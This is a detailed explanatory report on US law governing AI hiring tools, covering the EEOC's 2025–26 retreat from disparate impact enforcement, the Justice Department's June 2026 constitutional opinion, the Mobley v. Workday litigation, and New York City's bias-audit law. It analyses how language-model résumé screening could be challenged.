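On his first day in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. A few days later he ordered agencies to review the policies they had adopted under it. The EEOC took down its AI documents on 27 January, Cullen reported the next day in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025). *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a note to employers from the law firm Cooley, lists the 2023 guidance among the removed documents, along with a 2022 document on tools that screen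 out people with disabilities.

Lawyers who represent employers told Cullen that the removal changed little, because the documents had only described existing law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers himself, replied that companies rely on such guidance most when courts have not yet addressed an issue, as with AI in hiring. Both points seem right. Employers had the same liability on 28 January as a week before, but they no longer had an official list of questions to ask a vendor.

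The administration then turned to disparate impact itself. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of all statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate impact liability. It also gave the EEOC's chair 45 days to assess every pending investigation and lawsuit based on disparate impact. The EEOC soon moved to drop its suit against the convenience store chain Sheetz, whose criminal record checks allegedly excluded Black, multiracial and Indigenous applicants more often than others. The EEOC also told state and local agencies that it would stop paying them to investigate disparate impact complaints.

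On 15 September 2025 an internal memo ordered EEOC staff to close, by the end of that month, every pending charge (a worker's formal complaint to the agency) that rested solely on disparate impact. If a charge also alleged intentional discrimination, staff could investigate only that part. Bradford Kelley, a former chief counsel to a Republican EEOC commissioner, said in the Associated Press article *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* that discrimination by AI systems is more likely to take the form of disparate impact, the type of claim that staff could no longer investigate.

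Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the memo in court. She had complained to the EEOC that delivery quotas which left no time for bathroom breaks fell harder on women, and the agency closed her charge on 29 September. The complaint in *Cross v. EEOC* (2025) argues that the EEOC must investigate every charge because Title VII uses the word "shall". It adds that in an investigation the EEOC can demand data from the employer and subpoena witnesses, and the worker can ask for the file before suing. A federal judge dismissed the case that November without deciding whether the memo was lawful. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025), he found that Cross lacked standing, meaning that she had not shown an injury a court could recognise and remedy.

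The new policy hurts a rejected applicant who suspects that a language model's screening was discriminatory more than it hurt Cross. Cross knew about the quotas because she had worked under them. An applicant cannot see the model's instructions or other applicants' scores, and an EEOC investigation was the main way to obtain them at public expense before going to court.

### The constitutional argument of June 2026

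In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the provisions are unconstitutional under that interpretation.

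The opinion's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court interprets as requiring equal treatment, not equal results. The federal government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. But nearly every hiring requirement excludes some group more than another. According to the opinion, an employer that can be liable for unequal outcomes alone will watch its racial totals and make decisions to change them. The government would then be using the threat of liability to cause discrimination that it could not practise itself. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

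The Office of Legal Counsel reads the statute narrowly rather than concluding that it must be struck down. It follows a common rule that when a statute can fairly be read in two ways, a lawyer should choose the reading that avoids a constitutional problem. The office reads disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. On this reading, unequal results lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The closest precedent is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting rights provision about discriminatory results in much the same way.

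This premise would defeat most legal claims about language models before anyone examined the details. An employer that rents a model, asks for a shortlist and never checks the overall results has no hidden purpose to expose. The model's disparities would be real but unintended, so under the opinion the rejected applicants would have no claim.

The opinion's reasoning is strongest for race, because courts apply a less strict test when the government classifies people by sex. Yet the opinion narrows Title VII for both. It does not cover age, because age discrimination does not raise the same constitutional problem.

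### Three limits, applied to a model that ranks résumés

The Office of Legal Counsel derives three limits from this premise and treats each as essential. One lowers the bar for business necessity, so that an employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Many common requirements would count as job related unless a claimant proved otherwise. The opinion's examples include aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the same kinds of requirement that Duke Power unsuccessfully defended in *Griggs*.

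An employer with a résumé-ranking model could meet this standard simply by stating that comparing résumés with a job description is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist and that software does it faster than recruiters. In the earlier example of a model that favoured unbroken employment records and produced an impact ratio of 0.73, the employer would not have to show that employment gaps predict job performance. A claimant would have to show that the ranking was close to arbitrary, for instance that it depended on the order in which résumés appeared in the prompt.

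The limit on causation is the closest to existing law, since the 1991 Act already requires a claimant to prove that a particular practice causes the gap. But the opinion requires "robust" proof, starting with the complaint that opens the lawsuit. An applicant who received only a rejection email may not know that a model ranked her, let alone how it ranked other people. She could cite published tests of the same model, but those results can change with the job, the prompt and the cutoff. She usually can't get the employer's own figures until a judge has allowed the case to proceed.

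The opinion also requires the practice itself, not an outside factor, to cause the disparity. Under that rule, an employer could blame a skewed ranking on differences in the applicants' work histories. Duke Power could have made the same argument, because it did not run the schools that left so few Black men in North Carolina with diplomas, but the Supreme Court still held the company responsible for turning that difference into a barrier to jobs. The opinion also omits the exception for decision-making processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, which may be a claimant's best answer when a model returns a single score.

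Finally, the claimant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The opinion requires an alternative for every claim, whereas Title VII requires one only if the employer has proved business necessity.

Finding an equally good substitute for a written test can take years of research, but with a language model, a claimant who had the old applications could try one out in an afternoon. She would still have to prove that the new ranking was just as good, which is difficult if nobody measured how good the original was. The adjustment that nearly closed the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests also somewhat lowered the models' scores for general knowledge. That loss may not affect how well a model reads résumés, but it would probably make it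 debatable whether the alternative is as good.

### The attack on validation studies

Under the Uniform Guidelines, using a selection procedure that has an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, generally in one of three ways. A criterion study checks whether scores predict performance. A content study checks whether the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study checks whether the procedure measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, that matters for the job.

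The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation under the Guidelines for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that ordinary employers cannot understand these rules, that the studies and the lawsuits over them are expensive, and that a company may find it easier to hire by race. It also objects that the Guidelines make the employer find the cause of a disparity, although Title VII puts that burden on the claimant. The Guidelines require no validation where there is no adverse impact, but the office argues that an employer cannot know whether there is one without first studying its results by race.

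The complaint about complexity is partly justified, especially for small companies, but some of the technical items exist for good reason. The opinion quotes one of them, on "restriction of score range", as an example of excessive detail. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a model's résumé scores predict good work. It has performance reviews only for the people it hired, and the model gave nearly all of them 8 or more out of 10. Within such a narrow range, even a good model may seem to predict nothing, so an employer that doesn't adjust for the missing low scorers might wrongly conclude that its model is useless.

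A criterion study also suits a language model best. A content study fits poorly because a résumé is not a sample of the work in most jobs. A construct study would have to show that the model detects a trait from a page of text, not just a fluent writing style. If the employer need not do any of these studies, the law presumes that the ranking is related to the job. That presumption is easier to defend for an aptitude test backed by decades of research than for a general-purpose model the employer recently adopted.

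### Replies to the opinion

The most direct reply is that the text of the 1991 Act puts the burden of persuasion on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favour reverses that burden. Even under *Wards Cove*, whose treatment of business necessity Congress rejected, the test was whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", which is a higher standard than convenience.

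The opinion also cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective once cost is considered, but Congress had tied the concept of an alternative to the law as it stood the day before that decision. The government can answer that *Wards Cove* was quoting Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson*, from a year earlier. But only four justices supported that part of her opinion, so the rule was probably not settled law in June 1989.

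*Griggs* is harder for the Office of Legal Counsel to explain. If disparate impact were only a means of detecting intent, the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose should have ended the case. The office responds in its opinion that this finding was controversial, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests, and that there was "at least a serious risk" of intentional discrimination. This is persuasive as history but does not explain the decision well, since the Court did not overturn the finding and wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

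Courts do not have to follow the opinion. The National Women's Law Center cites a March 2026 case in which a federal court in California rejected the same office's reading of a different statute, which governs the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also argues that *Callais* is irrelevant because that case concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment.

The opinion's future probably depends on whether *Callais* extends to employment. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Callais* it narrowed a statute that lower courts had read broadly for decades, and a majority could do the same to Title VII. However, existing law already avoids the danger the Court described in 2015, because a disparity alone does not make an employer liable for a practice it can justify.

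### What private claimants can still do

A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, which told the Associated Press that it still accepts all charges and notifies the employers. When the agency closes the charge, it sends her a notice of her right to sue, and she has 90 days to go to court. *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path*, a note from another law firm, Duane Morris, therefore advises employers to keep auditing their hiring for disparate impact despite the agency's retreat.

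Once a judge allows the case to proceed, the applicant can demand the model's scores, its instructions and the record of who advanced. Her lawyer must bear the cost and risk of getting that far. The expense may be easier to justify in a suit for thousands of applicants ranked by the same model than in a suit over one lost job, so private enforcement is likely to concentrate on large employers and vendors. In 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting the private plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against the maker of a screening tool.

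Older applicants have a further advantage in court because the June 2026 opinion does not cover the age discrimination statute. That statute has its own disparate impact rule, under which an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age. But the EEOC closed age charges too under its memo, so these claimants must also gather evidence without the agency's help. They can also still bring claims under state law.

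### The Uniform Guidelines and the demographic reports

The EEOC has begun to turn the opinion into regulation, with separate plans for the two parts of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a final rule that would rescind the interpretive part, which contains the validation framework. The rule was planned for November 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, had already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July, citing the opinion.

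Employers would also lose the Guidelines' methods for validating a hiring tool, which courts had long accepted as a way to prove business necessity. National Law Review calls this a safe harbor and notes that the liability it protected against remains in the statute. Courts may keep using the same standards because they rest on decades of research and case law, but employers could no longer be sure that a court would accept a study that followed them. Claimants would lose the official source of the four-fifths rule, although they could still rely on statistical significance.

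The plan for the record-keeping rules matters more to claimants. These rules require employers to keep records that can be used to compare a selection procedure's results by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC must propose their repeal and take public comments before it can drop them. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed its approval of the record-keeping in June 2026, through June 2029. Without such records, nobody can directly calculate a model's selection rates for each group. A claimant's expert might have to guess applicants' race from their names and addresses, and the employer would dispute those guesses.

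The EEOC also wants to stop collecting annual demographic reports, the best known being the EEO-1. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, explains that employers with at least 100 workers must count them by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the commissioners voted 2-1 to propose ending the requirement, and the comment period ran until 24 August. Employers must keep filing until the EEOC publishes a final rule.

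Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) recounts the commissioners' debate. Lucas argued that the reports make employers classify workers by race even when no one suspects discrimination, and that the agency can use subpoenas when it needs data. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said that the reports reveal patterns that individual complaints do not. Her argument seems especially relevant to hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. If several companies adopted the same model and the makeup of their new hires then changed in the same way, the reports might give an investigator a reason to examine the model.

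The reports are weak evidence in a lawsuit, however, because they count employees rather than applicants and do not show which tools an employer used. After *Wards Cove*, a claimant needs figures on the qualified people who applied or could have applied, so the applicant records are much more useful to her. An employer whose model treats groups alike will need the same figures to prove it.

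## Mobley v. Workday: a suit against the maker of a screening tool

In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing the maker of a screening tool rather than the employers that turned them down. Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the case as the first to broadly target the algorithms behind such software. After almost four years of litigation, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has so far ruled on whether applicants can sue a vendor and under which laws, and has ruled provisionally on whether thousands of them can sue together.

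### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the suit in February 2023. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One was a job at Hewlett Packard with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race and age.

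Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that the discrimination statutes covered Workday or identify a specific practice that caused a disparity, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let him try again, and he filed a fuller version a month later. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC supported him that spring, before its change of policy, and cited guidance that it later deleted.

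### The vendor as the employer's agent

The federal statutes on job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). She pointed out that Title VII, the age discrimination statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an outside company becomes such an agent when an employer hands over one of its traditional functions. One of those courts held a retirement plan's administrator liable for calculating benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments.

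Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. Otherwise, she reasoned, the plan administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had ruled that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents, and Workday relied on that ruling. Lin replied that the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect people with limited resources and had expected employers facing liability to control their own staff. Neither reason fits a large vendor whose tools its customers do not closely control. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's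 lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable if the vendor were not.

Lin did not extend this liability to every company whose software an employer uses. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the maker of an email program that sends out rejections.

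Two of Mobley's other theories failed. Workday was not an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. He also offered no facts to suggest that Workday meant to discriminate. He argued that the company knew its tools had unequal effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowledge of an effect is not intent. A vendor that kept selling a language model after reading a study showing it was skewed would therefore not be liable for disparate treatment on that ground alone.

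The remaining claim was disparate impact, which can survive a motion to dismiss if the alleged facts make a disparity and its cause plausible. Lin likened Mobley's record to that of 100 similar applicants all rejected by one employer, and said that the speed and timing of the rejections suggested automation. This is enough for a complaint, but it would be thin evidence at trial. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But someone with a 2% chance each time, perhaps because the jobs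 are popular, would have more than a 1 in 8 chance of getting none. One person's rejections also cannot show whether younger or White applicants with similar records did any better.

### The age collective and the "unified policy"

In February 2025 Mobley asked to turn his age claim into a collective action, a joint lawsuit that people must choose to join. Judges usually decide such requests in two stages. They first look mainly at the allegations, and if these are plausible, potential members receive notice of the suit. Once both sides have gathered evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says judges grant first-stage approval almost routinely, but believes Mobley's was the first in the country for a claim of age discrimination by AI in hiring.

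On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, an applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

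Members of a collective must be "similarly situated", but these people had applied for different jobs at different companies. Lin found that they had enough in common because Mobley had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system. The question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole group.

Workday replied that it does not recommend applicants, so the group had no members. The order describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought that a low score could count as a denied recommendation even if someone at the employer then made the decision.

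Workday also argued that its system is not uniform, since customers can switch features off and the effects may depend on each company's workforce. Lin answered that the group includes only people whose applications went through the AI. She added that in most large disparate impact cases, some branches of an organisation show a smaller gap than others or none at all, and claimants can still prove the net effect statistically. She left open whether the AI operates in a unified way, and Workday could present evidence on that later.

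Workday's last objection was that applicants' qualifications differ. Judge Lin held that applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice need only show that the tool made them compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Claims for money would need more individual proof.

Workday said that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep the victims uninformed. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired and described as separate. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined.

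### Can a job applicant bring an age claim?

Workday's best chance of defeating the age claim outright is the wording of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The relevant clause forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in a way that harms an individual's "status as an employee", while the matching clause in Title VII has expressly mentioned applicants since 1972. Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have concluded that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age statute: the Eleventh Circuit in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and the Seventh Circuit in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). *Kleber* concerned an advertisement for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience. The opposing argument is that the clause also protects "any individual", including an applicant, from losing employment opportunities.

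A federal court in northern California took that second view in 2017, and Lin followed it on 6 March 2026. Workday made two further arguments, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). It pointed to failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the statute, but Lin noted that the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected similar reasoning. It also argued that the 2017 decision was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lin found that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, she added, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding position that the statute covers applicants. That part of her reasoning would be weaker if the EEOC changed its position.

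Workday then asked to take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit. Lin refused on 6 July because an appeal at that point would not advance the litigation, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of its stories on the case. Workday can raise the issue again after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit then sides with the other two appeals courts, the federal age claim will fail, which will end the whole collective.

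The age statute also gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does. Title VII requires an employer to prove business necessity, but under the age statute it must prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A less discriminatory alternative does not defeat that defence. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the statute allows disparate impact claims but ruled against a group of older police officers. Their city had given larger percentage raises to junior officers to match salaries in the region. The city's method was reasonable, which was enough even though there may have been other ways to match those salaries. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Court confirmed that the employer has the burden of proving this defence.

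Workday could say that the factor is skill, and few judges would call it unreasonable to compare an applicant's skills with a job posting. Workday would not need a validation study, but it would have to show that the scores reflect skill. That may be hard for a vendor whose model produces scores nobody can explain, because the vendor must name the factor before it can prove that it is reasonable.

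Opaque software can also hurt the claimants. Congress amended Title VII, but not the age discrimination statute, to let plaintiffs challenge a decision-making process as a whole when its elements cannot be separated. Older applicants must therefore identify the particular practice that harms them, even when the software makes it hard to isolate.

### California law and the claims added in 2025

In November 2025 the plaintiffs sought to add three named applicants, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin allowed the late additions, but Law360 reported that in January 2026 she said there was evidence the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The remark matters because a judge who certifies a class must be satisfied that its lawyers can represent it properly.

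The state claims extend the case well beyond California, since many of the applicants live and applied for jobs elsewhere. In March Lin dismissed these claims because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to the state. The plaintiffs then added that Workday designs, maintains and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that their applications were scored and rejected there. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she did not regard this as applying California law outside the state, because the alleged wrongdoing happened inside it. A week earlier she had told Workday that its "odd" argument might instead expose it to the laws of all 50 states.

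Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin rejected this argument under *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an agent is directly responsible for its own part in activities the state law regulates. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove a separate case against each employer. The state claims also include age discrimination, so they might survive even if an appeals court threw out the federal age claim.

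The June ruling covered three other disputes. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, may pursue her claim that the tools detect proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday had argued only that she lacked permission to add this theory, so Lin did not decide whether it is sound. Lin dismissed FaithLinh Rowe's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American because Rowe had not asked for permission to add it. This did not affect Mobley's race claim on behalf of Black applicants. Lin also struck out a theory that Workday is liable for using the same procedures to hire its own staff.

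### The fight over Workday's bias tests

Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs wanted the data from its bias tests. On 1 June 2026, Law360 reported, a federal judge ruled that Workday does not have to hand over the data because attorney-client privilege protects it.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. It does not usually cover the underlying facts, such as the score a tool gave a particular applicant, or work that a company would have done anyway for business reasons. A vendor that has its lawyers direct a bias audit therefore has a good chance of keeping an unfavourable result from claimants. But a company generally cannot rely on a privileged test as evidence while refusing to let the other side examine it,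 so Workday may have to choose between keeping its tests secret and using them in its defence.

Without the tests, the plaintiffs must produce their own statistics. In her May 2025 order, Lin thought they could do this. Workday can see which customers have switched on AI features, and it hosts the applicants' data. Its contracts forbid it to look at that data but make an exception for court orders. Lin suggested graduation years could stand in for age where birth dates were missing. Workday now says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages and that their expert did not analyse age.

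### What the plaintiffs must still prove

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, such a class would generally include everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

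Workday has also said publicly that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If true, that would be a strong answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is a weak answer to a claim of disparate impact, because an applicant's recent training or unbroken career can serve as a proxy for age.

The plaintiffs must first prove that a particular practice is at fault. They challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. The plaintiffs' own theory may make it harder to prove that a particular practice is at fault. They allege that Workday trains its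 AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If they are right, the same tool might favour young applicants or older ones, depending on the age of the workforce it was trained on.

The plaintiffs must also prove a gap between groups, and combining data from several employers can create a false one. If two employers each treat all age groups identically, but older people apply more often to the one that is harder to get into, the combined data will show a lower success rate for older applicants.

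| Employer | Under 40 who advance | 40 and over who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 of 700 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.00 |
| B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 0.67 |

The combined figures fail the four-fifths rule even though neither employer favours anyone. Pooling can also hide a real gap, as it did in the Stanford study of pymetrics, a company whose assessments Mobley says Workday's tools incorporate. An expert would therefore have to compare applicants for the same or similar jobs and then add up the differences. The expert would also have to account for unqualified applicants. Lin acknowledged in 2025 that including them might make disparate impact harder to prove, but she treated that as a problem the whole group would face at trial.

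Causation looks like the hardest element. The plaintiffs must show that the software causes the gap, rather than the recruiters who use it or the criteria employers choose. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on this. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, according to Workday, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

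The comparison between employers seriously weakens any inference from rejections alone, since an applicant who hears nothing from employers with the AI feature on or off has no particular reason to blame the AI. But it does not show that the AI is neutral. That would require comparing the gap between age groups at the two kinds of employer. If older applicants advanced at 90% of the younger applicants' rate where the feature was off, and at 70% where it was on, the difference would suggest that the feature put older applicants at a disadvantage. Figures from the same employer before and after it switched the feature on would be better evidence, because employers that choose AI screening may differ from the rest in other ways.

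Workday's point about recruiters is also only partly convincing. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely followed skewed recommendations, but the plaintiffs would need evidence of how Workday's customers use the scores.

### Two suits with other theories

In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in 2025, a rejected Black applicant sued the employer that used a screening tool, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone was an agent, and because the evidence concerns one company's vacancies, differences in how employers configure the tool are mostly not a problem. The applicant must still find out how the tool ranked other people.

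In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a 2026 case in California, the plaintiffs sue a vendor without alleging discrimination. HR Dive reports that they accuse Eightfold AI of gathering personal information from unverified outside sources, without applicants' knowledge or consent, and using it to rank them by "likelihood of success". They argue that such rankings are consumer reports, like credit reports, which people have a legal right to see and correct. A win would not show that the rankings are biased, but applicants who could see their own rankings would have some of the evidence that Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get.

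### From Workday's tools to language models

The Workday tools that Lin has described use machine learning to match or score applications, and neither of her two main orders mentions language models. The period at issue also begins in 2020, before employers commonly used language models. But her reasoning on agency depends on the function the employer hands over, not on the technology, so it should apply to a vendor that sells a screening product built on a language model.

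It is less clear whether Lin's test would reach the developer of a general-purpose model. If a recruiter pastes 40 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the developer can say that it offers an all-purpose product, like a spreadsheet, and never agreed to take over anyone's hiring. A lawyer for the recruiter or a rejected applicant could reply that a spreadsheet applies a rule its user has typed in, while the chatbot supplies its own criteria for a good candidate. The test covers both whether the tool takes part in the decision and whether the employer delegated a function to the company behind it. The developer seems to meet the first part more clearly than the second.

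Surface alignment does little to protect a vendor here. A model that refuses to discard every applicant over 40 is refusing the task in Lin's spreadsheet example, where the vendor would not have been liable anyway. Those refusals are irrelevant when the same model ranks applicants at an employer's ordinary request. A claimant might even cite them as evidence that the product exercises its own judgement and does more than follow customers' instructions.

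The "unified policy" finding transfers less easily to language models. A vendor whose customers write their own prompts could cite Karvonen and Marks, whose results changed with the wording of the prompt, to argue that each customer's system needs separate proof. A vendor that runs the same prompt for every customer would have a weaker argument than Workday. The direction of the skew is also uncertain. The models in those experiments favoured candidates with links to Morehouse, so Mobley's Morehouse degree, which he suspects counted against him, might have helped him with a recent language model.

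## New York City's Local Law 144 and its bias audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit, a statistical check of the tool's outcomes by group, within the past year. Employers must publish the results, unlike those of Workday's bias tests, which attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold from Mobley's lawyers. The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4, according to Fortune (2021), and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

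### What employers must do

The statute, which AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* reproduces in full, puts these duties on employers and employment agencies, not on vendors. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must post on its website a summary of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

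The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does each missing notice. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, but it does not limit their other rights to sue.

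The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out its detailed requirements in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

### Which tools count

The statute covers software derived from machine learning, statistics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rule, that phrase applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

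A language model that returns "7 out of 10" or a ranked list clearly produces a simplified output, but it is less clear whether one that writes a paragraph about each candidate does. The rule exempts tools that only translate or transcribe text and does not mention summaries. A summary ending in "recommend for interview" probably counts as simplified output. The same summary without those words may not, though it could influence a recruiter just as much.

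The weighting test gives employers more room to avoid an audit. Suppose an employer bases 30% of its decision on a model's score, 35% on experience and 35% on a recruiter's impression. The score is not the heaviest criterion, so the employer needs no audit. An employer that uses the same model and prompt but gives the score 40% does need one. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge them. The weights may also understate the model's influence, because a recruiter who has seen the score may let it shape her impression, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

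The rule covers tools that replace human decision-making, and also tools that assist a person if their output carries the most weight. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool that only screens résumés at an early stage needs an audit. Many employers nonetheless consider themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making", according to Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, in an interview cited by NYSSCPA (2024), the New York accountants' society. That alone does not exempt them. If recruiters open only the applications at the top of a ranked list, the employer has relied on the ranking alone to reject the rest. But an employer whose recruiters read every application and treat the model's ranking as advice has a good argument that it is outside the law.

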